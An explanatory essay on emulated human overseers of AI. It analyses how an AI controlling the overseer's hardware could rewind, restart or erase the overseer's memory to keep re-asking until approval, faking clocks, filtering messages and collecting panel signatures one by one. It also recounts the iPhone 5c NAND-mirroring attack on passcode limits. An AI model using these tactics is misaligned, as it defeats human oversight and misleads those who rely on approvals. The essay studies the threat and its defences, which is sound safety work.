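# Rewinding, restarting and erasing the memory of emulated human overseers

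## What an emulated overseer is and what control of its hardware allows

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the processes of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. In work on AI safety, several writers have proposed using emulated people to supervise AI systems, or as safe AI systems themselves. An emulated overseer is a human emulation whose approval an AI system needs before acting.

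An emulated overseer is a program, so whoever runs it can save it, stop it and load the saved copy again. This makes it vulnerable in a way that a person in an office is not. Suppose the AI that needs approval also controls the computers that run the overseer. If the overseer refuses a request, the AI can load a copy saved before the request, reword the request and ask again. The overseer will not remember refusing, and the AI can repeat this until it gets a yes.

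No emulated overseer exists, so nobody has seen this attack happen, and little has been written about it. People in online forums have discussed how an emulated person might stop others from running old backups of them, but no paper seems to examine an AI that resets its own overseer. Most claims about the attack are therefore inferences from computer security, neuroscience or decision theory.

### How far the technology has come

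*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. An overseer has to be an emulation in this sense because it must judge requests that nobody foresaw, and an imitation of somebody's past verdicts is least reliable on those requests.

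Zanichelli and colleagues also list what a model needs to count as an emulation, including a complete and accurate map of the connections between neurons (a connectome) and full plasticity, meaning that connections grow and disappear as the brain runs. Plasticity matters for the attack because a brain model whose connections never change forms no lasting memories. It could not remember a refusal for long, so an attacker would have little to remove.

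A snapshot is a complete saved copy of a running program's state. For an overseer, that includes the mind and its surroundings, such as the virtual room and a half-read message on the desk. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a human brain model made of the simplest kind of digital neuron would need one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and about 20,000 graphics processors. That is 50 to 150 gigabytes per processor, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. If each processor saved its own share, an operator could probably take a snapshot before every request. A more detailed emulation would need more storage, perhaps far more.

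Running speed is the other property that separates an emulation from a person. It depends on the hardware, so a machine that ran an overseer a thousand times faster than life would take it through an eight-hour working day in about 29 seconds. Today's simulations run slower than life. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that the model covered about five minutes of biological time and ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so an hour of thought would take five days. Most of the delay came from moving signals between processors, which is an engineering problem. The wiring was a more serious problem. The team extrapolated it from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron five to ten times too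 few connections, so the model would not count as an emulation of that author.

Most of the progress is in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The closest recordings covered about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Complete wiring maps existed only for small organisms. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of individual connections was about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

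In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a published model of the fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to a simulated fly body. The virtual fly steers towards food by taste, stops to groom off virtual dust and then eats. Eon Systems acknowledges in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that separately trained controllers do the walking, that the team chose by hand how brain signals map onto movement, and that learning and plasticity are largely missing. In September Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system made by the HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and partners. Within two weeks people had posted many demonstrations online of virtual flies supposedly playing video games. Mineault (2026),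 in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the fly in the title had trained on one music track and could not play others. He also lists what a connectome leaves out, such as the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each neuron.

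Schons guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, if somebody first emulates a brain of under a million neurons. He allows for an error of 20 to 50 years. He expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will pool data from many brains. An emulated overseer would also need one individual's memories and personality, because people would trust the overseer based on their trust in that person. Schons calls transferring these even more speculative.

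### Why anyone would want an emulated overseer

Human oversight of an AI does not require emulation. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a proposal published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that an AI assistant ask its user for approval before any consequential action, such as spending the user's money or firing someone, perhaps with a quiz to check that the user has understood. This works as long as there is time to wait for a human.

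Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, describes how waiting for human supervisors slows emulations down. His scenario reverses the roles discussed here, with humans supervising untrusted emulations. Early emulations might be unstable, having lost much of the original person, and might try to escape or sabotage the project. A trustworthy team of emulations on hardware a hundred times faster could do a development team's work about a hundred times faster. An untrusted team loses part of that gain because it has to stop for human input, although he argues that the speedup could still be large. If biological supervisors are the bottleneck, one obvious option is to speed up the supervisor too, which is possible only if the supervisor is an emulation.

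The second attraction is that an emulated person, or upload, would have human values from the start. In the working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin is pessimistic about making a superintelligent AI safe. He proposes that an upload serve as what Ben Goertzel calls an "AI Nanny", a system that watches the world and prevents anyone from building a dangerous AI. He argues that an upload would understand instructions in context and that people already know how humans usually fail. Its makers could also raise its abilities in measured, reversible steps by running it faster or adding copies, while the upload would find it hard to improve itself because its code would be too large and messy for it to understand. Turchin would choose someone trained in moral philosophy and AI safety who is comfortable with having many copies that are "often rebooted".

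Turchin's nanny polices the world rather than judging one AI's requests, but most of his reasons for it also apply to an overseer, as do the objections he lists. People abuse power, their moods fluctuate, most of them would rather not be switched off, and an upload may feel like a prisoner or a slave. He answers that testing and the support of narrow AI tools would catch bad behaviour. This answer is weak on moods, because a test samples a mind in only some states and an attacker may be able to choose a state that was not tested. He also estimates that a thousandfold speedup would bring only a logarithmic gain in performance. If he is right, a fast overseer can spend a subjective week on every request and still miss something that a much more capable AI has hidden in it.

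Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, makes the boldest version of the argument from values. He treats a fast emulation as an existence proof, since scanning a person and running the copy faster would produce a more capable agent that still cares about what the original cared about. He cautions that the copy would drift from the original over time without countermeasures, that running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane, and that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. His hopeful case also assumes that the emulation's basic needs are met, including a "secure computational substrate", which an overseer lacks if an AI controls its hardware.

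### Who controls what

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot touch. No source gives one for an emulated overseer. The simplest in which the attack makes sense looks like this:

| Part of the system | Who controls it | What control allows |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | The AI | Pausing, slowing and running the overseer |
| Storage | The AI | Keeping snapshots and choosing which one to load |
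| Clock | The AI | Showing the overseer any date and time |
| Network | The AI | Choosing which messages reach the overseer and which verdicts leave |
| The approved action | An outside party, such as a bank or a grid operator | Acting only on the overseer's approval |

The approval is worth having because of the last row. If the AI could move the money or switch the grid by itself, it would not need anyone's approval.

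In many designs, an AI with this much control would not need to persuade the overseer, because it could forge the approval or edit the overseer's mind until it agreed. Resets would then be a minor problem by comparison. The reset attack matters where forgery fails, and there are at least a few plausible ways it could fail.

The overseer's approval may be a cryptographic signature made with a secret key that the AI cannot reach. The overseer might run in a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program is running. The operator still decides when the program runs, what messages it receives and which stored files it gets back. In that setting the AI cannot read the overseer's thoughts or take its key, so it can get a signed approval only if the overseer gives one.

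The outside party might also check more than the signature. A cautious grid operator would call the overseer and ask for its reasons. The overseer might be unable to justify an approval that an attacker had planted, but if the AI persuaded it on the fortieth attempt, it will defend the decision in good faith because it believes there was only one attempt.

Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes an agent whose actions are rated by what an overseer, "Hugh", would say if asked. Such an agent gains nothing by forging a yes, because a forgery is not something Hugh would say. A yes that Hugh gives after forty resets is harder to rule out, because the rule does not specify how the question is worded or what state he is in when he hears it. An AI that never forged approval could still get it this way, and might do so without showing anything in training that its designers would recognise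 as deceit. This is speculation about a hypothetical agent, but the problem comes from the rule's wording and does not require malice.

The likelihood that an AI would control an overseer's machines depends partly on how well they can be secured. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) ties the risks of emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing time, but expect it to destabilise geopolitics if computing time is easy to steal. They lean tentatively towards thinking the computers can be made secure. However, they were considering whole societies with many machines and owners. An overseer's safety depends on one installation, and the AI under supervision has the most to gain from breaking into it, though it would not have to break in if it already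 managed the data centre's servers.

### Rewind, restart and selective erasure

For example, an overseer might be a retired engineer who runs at ordinary human speed. At nine on Monday morning, the AI saves a snapshot of her, then asks her to approve a plan that would give it control of a city's water pumps. At eleven she refuses because the plan leaves no manual override. This exchange is a session, which is one presentation of a request, from its opening to a verdict or an interruption.

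To rewind her (programmers also say "roll back"), the AI loads the nine o'clock snapshot and continues from there. She remembers her breakfast and everything before it, but not the plan, her objection or anything else from the two hours after nine. She has no sense of missing time, since her mind is in the same state as it was at nine. She can't detect the rewind by introspection, so any clue has to come from outside, such as a clock that shows Tuesday or a colleague's message about a conversation she doesn't remember. The AI controls the clock and the network, so it can set the clock and filter her messages. It could also load a later snapshot, say from half past ten, when she had already conceded half the plan.

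The more the world has changed since the snapshot, the more the AI has to fake when it rewinds her. The high speed that would make her useful as an overseer leaves little time for such changes, which removes most of the evidence she might have used to detect a rewind. At a thousand times human speed, her two hours last about seven seconds. Almost nothing happens outside in that time, so the AI can rewind her and still show her the correct time and her real mail, at least if the clock does not show seconds.

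A restart (or reset) loads the same fixed starting snapshot every time. If the overseer's employers took that snapshot on the Friday before she began work, then on each restart she knows only what she knew that Friday. A rewound overseer keeps her memories of earlier weeks in the job, along with any suspicion that has built up over them, but a restarted one keeps neither. She may well know that she works this way, if someone told her before that Friday. Even then, she can't work out from her lack of memories how many sessions she has already worked, because she would have none of the job at either the first session or the five-hundredth.

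Selective erasure edits the present state. On Wednesday, the clock is right, the mail is genuine, and she remembers Monday's breakfast and all of Tuesday, but not the two hours about the pumps. The AI no longer has to fake the world, but it has to edit her memory correctly. A refusal leaves traces beyond the record of it. She might find a blank stretch in her Monday or a note in her own words, or feel a distrust of the water plan that she can't explain. How much would remain depends on how brains store memories.

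Erasing a memory is also much harder than rewinding or restarting the overseer. The AI would have to find the memory among billions of neurons and change it without visible damage. This requires reading the overseer's state, which encryption would prevent. To rewind or restart the overseer, the AI only has to replace a newer file with an older one, which it can do even if the files are encrypted.

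### The case for keeping snapshots

Designers could respond by forbidding snapshots, but they would lose several benefits. An overseer without a backup dies if its hardware fails. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) also sees saved states as a way to produce emulations that people can trust. Developers could exhaustively test copies of one saved state with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software, and every new copy would start with the same motives and loyalties. Copies might change their values as their experiences diverged, so Shulman proposes running each one for a short time and then replacing it with a fresh copy of the same state. He adds that copies would be more productive if the saved state came from a moment when the person was rested and sharp.

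Restarting the overseer each morning would address the drift that worries Wyeth. It would also hinder an AI that tried to wear her down or befriend her over months, because she would start each day with no memory of it. But the AI would still remember her, so after a hundred restarts it would have a hundred sessions' worth of knowledge about how she argues, while she would have none about it.

Shulman even describes a case in which emulated supervisors are reset on purpose. Two rival powers send joint teams of emulations into each other's territory to check that both keep a treaty, and regularly revert the teams to saved states so that they cannot carry military secrets home. But the teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, all members can inspect what the system feeds them, and each member has an independent way to alert the outside world. The arrangement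 depends on these protections. A coalition that resets its own inspectors under an agreed rule erases only the secrets it meant to erase. If the inspected party controlled the resets, it could show the inspectors a missile site, hear their protest and then restore them to a state saved before they saw it.

### Why a valid signature does not show that a state is current

The natural defence is to have the overseer's trusted hardware reject any snapshot that someone has tampered with. Cryptographic hashes and signatures are good at detecting tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature combines such a fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public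 key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file.

Suppose the hardware signs each snapshot of the engineer when saving it. The AI can then no longer alter or forge a snapshot. But on Tuesday it can still hand back Monday's nine o'clock snapshot with its original signature, and the check will succeed because the file is authentic and unaltered. The snapshot lacks freshness, the property of being the latest version.

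Adding a date to the signed file is of limited help, because the date shows when the hardware saved the snapshot but not whether the AI holds a later one. The refusal the overseer signed on Monday at eleven doesn't protect her either, because the AI controls the network and never sends it.

The outside party can do somewhat better with a challenge. The grid operator picks a random number on Tuesday and accepts only a verdict that the overseer has signed together with that number. The AI then cannot pass off an old yes as a new one, because nobody knew the number before Tuesday. But the AI can still rewind the engineer to Monday morning and have her sign Tuesday's number. The challenge proves that her answer is new, but not that it came from the latest version of her mind. To check that, someone has to keep a record of her latest state where the AI cannot replace it with an older one.

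## Asking again until the overseer approves

Without such a record, only computing time limits how often the AI can ask. Suppose the plan for the city's water pumps is dangerous. The retired engineer is a careful judge, but in any one session she has a 1 percent chance of missing the danger and approving. This rate and all the others for her are assumptions.

Call the chance p. She refuses with probability 1 - p, and if the sessions are independent of each other, she refuses n times in a row with probability (1 - p)^n. The AI therefore gets at least one approval with probability

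1 - (1 - p)^n

If the chance of approval in each session, p, is 1 percent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 percent after one session, 63 percent after 100 and 99.3 percent after 500. The first approval takes 1/p sessions on average, here 100, and half the time it comes within 69.

A hundred two-hour sessions take more than eight days at ordinary human speed. At a thousand times that speed, they take 12 minutes, and 500 sessions take an hour. The average time the AI needs grows only in proportion to the overseer's care. If she were ten times as careful, with a p of 0.1 percent, the AI would need 1,000 sessions on average, which would take two hours at the faster speed.

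### What the approval is worth

The city's water company operates the pumps and acts only on the engineer's signed approval. Suppose that before hearing from her, the company considers the plan as likely to be good as bad, and that in one session she approves a good plan 90 percent of the time and a bad one 1 percent of the time. Her approval is then 90 times as likely if the plan is good. By Bayes' rule, it should raise the company's odds that the plan is good from 1:1 to 90:1, a probability of about 99 percent.

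Now suppose the AI rewinds the overseer after every refusal, for up to 100 sessions, and reports the first approval. A good plan is practically certain to be approved, and a bad plan has a 63 percent chance. An approval is then only 1.6 times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one.

| Hidden sessions allowed | Chance that a bad plan gets an approval | Chance that an approved plan is good |
|---|---|---|
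| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50% |

At 500 sessions nearly every plan gets approved, so an approval barely changes the company's estimate of whether the plan is good. If the company starts with a more sceptical prior, for example a 10 percent chance that the plan is good, an approval raises that chance to 91 percent after one session and 15 percent after 100 hidden ones, but leaves it at about 10 percent after 500.

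Even a suspicion of an attack makes approval less reliable. If a plan is as likely to be good as bad before review, and the company thinks there is a one in ten chance that the AI used up to 100 hidden sessions, the chance that an approved plan is bad rises from 1.1 percent to 7.4 percent. The engineer can't tell whether there were hidden sessions, because she remembers one session either way.

The approval alone doesn't show how many times the overseer refused first. If the company knew that she had refused once, it should put the chance that the plan is good at 90 percent. That chance falls to 48 percent after two refusals and to under 9 percent after three. Good plans usually pass in the first session or two, while bad ones typically take dozens, so a complete record would separate them quickly. The 61 percent in the table is an average over both kinds, for someone who can't see the record.

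### Whether the sessions are independent

A deterministic program that starts from the same snapshot and receives the same input at the same moments gives the same output, so an emulation's sessions aren't the independent coin tosses that the formula assumes. If the AI rewinds the engineer to nine o'clock and presents the same request, she will refuse in the same words for the same reason. An emulation might use random numbers to imitate the noise in real neurons, but ordinary software calculates these from a stored starting value. That value would be part of the snapshot, so the noise would repeat too.

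The AI therefore has to change something, such as the wording or the snapshot it starts from. p then becomes the share of all the versions the AI might present that would get a yes. If the AI picks versions at random, the formula holds. If it makes only trivial changes, it may get the same refusal a hundred times, and those hundred sessions count for little more than one. An AI that learned from each refusal could choose better than at random, and the formula would underestimate its chance of getting a yes.

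Nobody can rewind a person, but some experts have answered the same question twice without being told it was a repeat. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 fingerprint examiners 25 pairs of prints each that they had judged about seven months earlier. In the first test, these examiners had wrongly ruled out a match in 8.8 percent of their comparisons of prints from the same finger. If this mistake were equally likely in every such comparison, they would have repeated it 8.8 percent of the time, but they repeated 68 out of 226 mistakes, or 30 percent.

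The more relevant cases for the engineer are those in which the examiner avoided the mistake the first time, because the AI asks again only after she has rightly refused. Examiners made the mistake on the retest in 24 of 792 such cases, or 3 percent. (This figure is not quite comparable to the 8.8 percent, because the 792 include prints that the examiner thought too poor to compare.) Someone who gets a question right once is less likely than average to get it wrong the next time, so the formula probably overestimates the AI's chance of getting approval.

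Still, the examiners changed their minds fairly often. They repeated their definite verdicts about 90 percent of the time on comparisons they had called easy or moderate, but only about 70 percent on difficult ones. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to borderline cases where an examiner has to choose a category. Similarly, a plan the engineer finds borderline would be the easiest to get approved by asking again. The analogy is loose, because the examiners had lived through seven months between the two tests and nobody was trying to get a particular answer out of them.

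### When nobody knows how easily she can be fooled

A simple way to model such persistence is to suppose that the engineer has a fixed but unknown p for this plan. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Beta(1, 99) has an average of 1 percent, like the earlier example, but it spreads p over a range of values, with much of the probability close to zero. Its density is 99(1 - p)^98. The chance that she refuses n times in a row is the average of (1 - p)^n over this density, which is the integral of 99(1 - p)^(98 + n) from 0 to 1, or 99/(99 + n).

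| Sessions | Chance of no approval, p known to be 1% | Chance of no approval, p from Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% |

The difference comes from the overseers who are very hard to fool. A long run of refusals is evidence that the overseer is one of them, and after n refusals the chance of approval in the next session falls to 1/(100 + n). Half of all cases still end within 99 sessions, but the average number of sessions is now infinite because the remaining cases can go on for so long.

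In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) work out the general rule for language models that get many tries at a problem. They start from the same formula, 1 - (1 - p)^k for k tries, so the chance of failing every try at a single problem falls exponentially with k. Averaged over many problems, that chance can fall much more slowly, as a power of k. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average falls like 1/k^b exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b - 1). Beta(1, 99) has a roughly constant density near zero, so b is 1 and ten times as many sessions leave about a tenth of the failures. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) also finds a power law, using a Beta distribution for the chance of failure instead of success.

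The average alone is therefore a poor guide to how long an overseer would keep refusing. Beta(2, 198) also has an average of 1 percent, but it puts less probability near zero, so the chance of no approval after 1,000 sessions is 2.7 percent instead of 9. Nobody knows which shape would fit a real overseer.

This uncertainty makes her approval only slightly stronger evidence that the plan is good. Under Beta(1, 99), a plan approved after up to 100 hidden sessions has a 67 percent chance of being good, compared with 61 percent when her error rate is fixed at 1 percent. With up to 500 sessions, the chance is 54 percent instead of 50.

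It also protects her less if the AI has other plans that would serve it equally well. Suppose the AI has ten bad plans and her susceptibility varies from plan to plan. If it tries each plan in up to 100 sessions, the probability of at least one approval is 99.9 percent, compared with 91 percent if it tries a single plan in 1,000 sessions. Switching plans won't help the AI if she is hard to fool in general.

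### A panel of three

Requiring three overseers to approve seems to be a large improvement. If each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly approving a bad plan, and they judge independently, the chance that all three approve it in one joint attempt is one in a million.

That figure applies only if the AI has to start over whenever anyone refuses. If it can rewind the members separately, it can work on the first until she signs, keep her signed approval, and move on to the second. Each approval takes 100 sessions on average, so all three take about 300. At a thousand times human speed, with two-hour sessions, that is 36 minutes, compared with about 83 days for a million joint attempts.

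The figure of 300 depends on the members running from separate snapshots, each member signing her own verdict, each signature remaining valid while the AI works on the other members, and nobody telling one member what another decided. If the water company accepted the three signatures only when they came from the same joint session, the AI could no longer collect them one by one. But the company would need proof that the session was joint, and the AI controls the members' clocks and network.

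The members could also confer in a shared virtual room before voting. If the AI then rewound only one of them, the other two would mention a discussion she couldn't remember, so it would have to rewind all three and get all three approvals from one meeting. That would take a million meetings on average if the members judged independently, but conferring lets them influence each other. A member who notices the missing manual override can warn the other two, which makes a joint approval even rarer. A confident member who is wrong can also persuade the others, and in the worst case all three always vote the same way, so a joint approval takes about 100 meetings. Conferring helps only if the members hear what the others actually said.

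Three experts tend to make the same mistakes even if they don't confer. Ulery and colleagues estimate that when one fingerprint examiner wrongly rules out a match, a second examiner of the same prints has a 19 percent chance of doing so too, more than twice the base rate of 8.8 percent. If a second examiner checked every such verdict, 1.7 percent of matching pairs would still be wrongly ruled out, compared with about 0.8 percent if the two judged independently. One in a million is therefore probably too optimistic for three overseers, especially if they had the same training.

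It would be better to give the third seat to someone whose hardware the AI doesn't control. The AI could still collect the first two approvals in about 200 sessions. On the same assumptions, its first request to the third member would have a 1 percent chance of approval, and if she refused, she would remember that when it asked again.

### Hidden refusals and unreported trials

Statisticians know this problem from medical research. If a test passes a useless drug one time in 20, a company that runs 20 trials of the drug has a 64 percent chance of at least one success. This is the engineer's formula with p at 5 percent and n at 20. If the company publishes only the success, its readers, like the water company, don't see the failures.

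The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically asks for two convincing trials before it approves a drug. It has set no limit on how many trials a company may run to get them, according to *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?*, a paper on the statistics of this rule. The paper also discusses aducanumab, which the agency approved after one success in two main trials. Accepting one success out of two nearly doubles the chance of approving a useless drug, compared with requiring success in a single trial.

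In *A simulation study of the strength of evidence*, van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis (2017) simulated drugs with exactly two successful trials out of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 20. They pooled the data from all the trials, including the failures, and calculated how much more likely those data were if the drug worked than if it didn't. The evidence that the drug worked was weaker when there were more trials. When the drug had a small real effect and two of 20 trials succeeded, with 20 patients per group, the pooled data pointed towards no effect in about 10 percent of simulations. When the drug had no effect and the number of trials was large, the pooled data usually pointed towards no effect, despite the two successes.

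They also describe optional stopping, a version of the error within a single trial. Researchers look at the results as they come in, add participants if the results are close to significant, and test again. The usual significance test is valid only if they fixed the number of participants in advance. An AI that stops at the first approval does the same thing. This misleads a water company because it sees only the last session. If the company could see every session, stopping early wouldn't mislead it, since the odds after two refusals and an approval are the same whatever made the AI stop.

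The FDA's files show how much companies and journals leave out. Companies seeking approval have to report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the agency, and *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared these files with journal articles. For 12 older antidepressants, journals accurately reported only 4 of the 37 trials that the FDA had not judged positive. For four newer drugs, they accurately reported 7 of 15 such trials, and they reported all 15 positive trials as positive. Leaving out or misreporting failures made the older drugs look about a third more effective than they were. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers many of the same trials, counts ten failed trials that were published as positive because the articles dropped unfavourable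 outcomes or changed which outcome was the main one.

Turner and colleagues think the improvement owes a lot to rules that make companies register trials publicly. The FDA also receives each study's plan before the study starts, so a company can't later pretend the study never happened. An equivalent rule for the engineer would require the AI to register each session with an outsider before starting it. The rule would need to be enforced. Turner and colleagues note that US authorities had left more than $5 billion in fines for unreported trial results uncollected.

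A failed drug trial also leaves witnesses, including patients, doctors and the company's own staff. A refusal that the AI has rewound leaves none.

AI companies have selected their best results in a similar way. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the leaderboard let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Some of those versions were probably better than others, so choosing the highest score partly selected for quality. But scores based on votes are noisy, and even if all 27 versions had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard errors above the true value. Most of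 the team worked at Cohere, which had an interest in the result because it submits models to the same leaderboard. They recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

### When asking again is useful

Running one saved person many times can also be a good way to get advice. Kaufman describes this in a blog post, *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013), and credits most of the ideas to Shulman. Copies of one person could each spend an hour on a different approach to a problem. People find it hard to reason as if something were true while they doubt it, so Kaufman suggests strongly assuring some copies that X is true and others that it is false. Researchers could also run experiments with copies of the same person in the treatment and control groups, which would remove much of the noise.

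Kaufman's version is nearly the same procedure as the attack, and it also gives some copies false information. But whoever asks the question sees all the answers and knows what each copy was told. If the engineer approves the pump plan after being assured that a manual override exists, she has approved a plan with an override. Her answer is useful to someone who knows what she was told, but misleading to a water company that sees only her signature.

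Repeated asking could even make an overseer more reliable. Suppose the water company ran the engineer five times from the same snapshot, worded the request differently each time, and required at least three approvals. If the sessions were independent, a good plan would pass 99 percent of the time and a bad one about once in 100,000. If her p came from Beta(1, 99), a bad plan would pass about once in 18,000, still far less often than the once in 100 for a single session. The company would have to start and count the sessions itself, because an AI in charge of them could run 500 and report only five, including three approvals.

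## The iPhone passcode limit defeated by restoring its storage

Smartphones limit how often anyone can guess the passcode, a limit that works only if the phone keeps an accurate count of wrong guesses. The iPhone 5c stored this count on the same memory chip as the user's files. An attacker who had copied the chip could restore the old count and keep guessing, much as the AI could rewind the engineer and keep asking.

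The phone became famous through a dispute between the FBI and Apple. After an attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people in December 2015, the FBI seized a suspect's locked iPhone 5c. In February 2016 the government obtained a court order requiring Apple to help unlock it, which Apple contested. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), an outside vendor then found a way in, and in March the government told the court it no longer needed Apple's help.

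### Restoring the count

A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values. The phone combines the passcode with a secret key built into its processor, which software can't read, so an attacker has to guess on the phone itself instead of copying the files to a faster computer. According to *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021), an iPhone takes about 80 milliseconds to process each guess. Without a limit on guesses, a machine could try all 10,000 codes in under 14 minutes.

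The limit on guesses provides most of the protection. *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (Markert, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) studied codes that 1,220 people had chosen for unlocking a phone. Against an attacker limited to 100 guesses, six-digit codes were little or no better than four-digit codes, because people pick predictable numbers.

The iPhone 5c imposed a wait of about five seconds after the fifth wrong guess and one minute after the sixth. Further wrong guesses led to waits of 5, 15 and 60 minutes. The owner could also set the phone to erase its data after ten wrong guesses in a row.

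Gillmor (2016) argued in *One of the FBI's Major Claims in the iPhone Case Is Fraudulent*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union during the dispute, that even the erasure was reversible. Overwriting all the files would take several minutes, so the phone destroyed only a key needed to read them. That key was also on the memory chip, so anyone with a copy of the chip could put it back. Later that month, FBI director James Comey said "It doesn't work" when reporters asked him about copying the chip.

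In September 2016, *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) showed that restoring an iPhone 5c's storage could defeat its passcode limit. NAND is the type of memory the phone uses, and mirroring means copying it. Skorobogatov, a hardware researcher at the University of Cambridge, removed the memory chip and copied its contents. After six wrong guesses he restored whatever had changed on the chip, and the phone accepted six more without the one-minute wait. A colleague who typed in the wrong codes at a demonstration described it on their research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper (2016).

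Each cycle of six guesses took 90 seconds on average, including restarting the phone. At that rate, trying every four-digit code would take about 40 hours. The number of guesses is also limited because this kind of memory chip wears out after a few thousand rewrites. Finding a four-digit code takes at most 1,667 rewrites, but finding a six-digit code could take more than 160,000, which would very likely destroy the chip.

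Skorobogatov avoided the wear by making working clones of the chip. He could prepare one clone while another was in the phone, which cut the time to 45 seconds for every six guesses. Trying all four-digit codes would then take about 20 hours, and trying all six-digit codes about three months. The parts cost less than $100.

The work was harder than Gillmor had made it sound. Skorobogatov had to decipher an undocumented protocol, and his first copies did not start the phone because they lacked some hidden data. But he never broke the encryption or learned the key in the processor. The phone still checked every guess correctly, but it relied on an out-of-date count of failed guesses.

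The FBI seems to have got in another way. *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist's iPhone* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a Washington Post report that the Australian company Azimuth Security used flaws in the phone's software. The FBI paid $900,000 for the method and found little of use on the phone, according to the Australian Computer Society's article *Australian firm hacked shooter's iPhone for FBI*.

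### Apple's separate counter

Moving the count to another chip would not have been enough, because an attacker might prevent the phone from recording a wrong guess. In *Apple iOS Hardware Assisted Screenlock Bruteforce*, Chell (2015) tested a £200 device from the phone repair trade on an iPhone 5s, which already had a separate security processor. The device entered codes automatically and cut the phone's power after each wrong guess, before the phone had saved the failure. It worked even with the erase option on. Each guess took about 40 seconds, so trying every four-digit code would take up to 111 hours.

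Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, part of the company's current security guide, describes a design that should stop both attacks. The Secure Enclave is the security processor, isolated from the main one. In devices first released since autumn 2020, Apple pairs it with a second chip that has its own memory and can detect physical tampering. That chip stores a count of attempts, a maximum, and the data for checking the passcode. It also controls access to a secret value that the phone needs to unlock the user's files. When someone enters a passcode:

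1. The Secure Enclave combines the passcode with the device's own key and sends the result to the chip.
2. The chip adds one to the count.
3. If the count is now above the maximum, which is ten on an iPhone, the chip erases its stored data for that passcode, and the user's files become permanently unreadable.
4. Otherwise, the chip checks the passcode. If it is right, the chip releases the secret value and sets the count back to zero.

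Cutting the power after a wrong guess no longer helps an attacker, because the chip has already counted the guess. Restoring the main storage doesn't help either, because the count and the secret value are stored elsewhere. Many older iPhones with a Secure Enclave used a simpler memory chip that only the Enclave could access and that had no security hardware of its own.

The phone also imposes longer waits than the 5c did. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* lists waits that rise from one minute after the fourth wrong guess to eight hours after the ninth, so reaching the tenth takes more than 12 hours. Restarting the phone during a wait makes that wait start over.

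A sound counter can still fail if the software around it has flaws. Markert and colleagues mention commercial tools that try to remove the limit on guesses, though these usually work only on certain phone models or software versions.

### The phone and the overseer

The parts of the two attacks correspond closely:

| iPhone 5c | Emulated overseer |
|---|---|
| A passcode guess | One presentation of the request |
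| The count of wrong guesses | The engineer's memory of earlier requests |
| The memory chip | The storage that holds her snapshots |
| Restoring the chip's old contents | Loading the nine o'clock snapshot |
| The secret key in the processor | Her signing key in trusted hardware |
| The attacker's list of codes already tried | The AI's memory of her refusals |
| The unlocked phone | Her signed approval |

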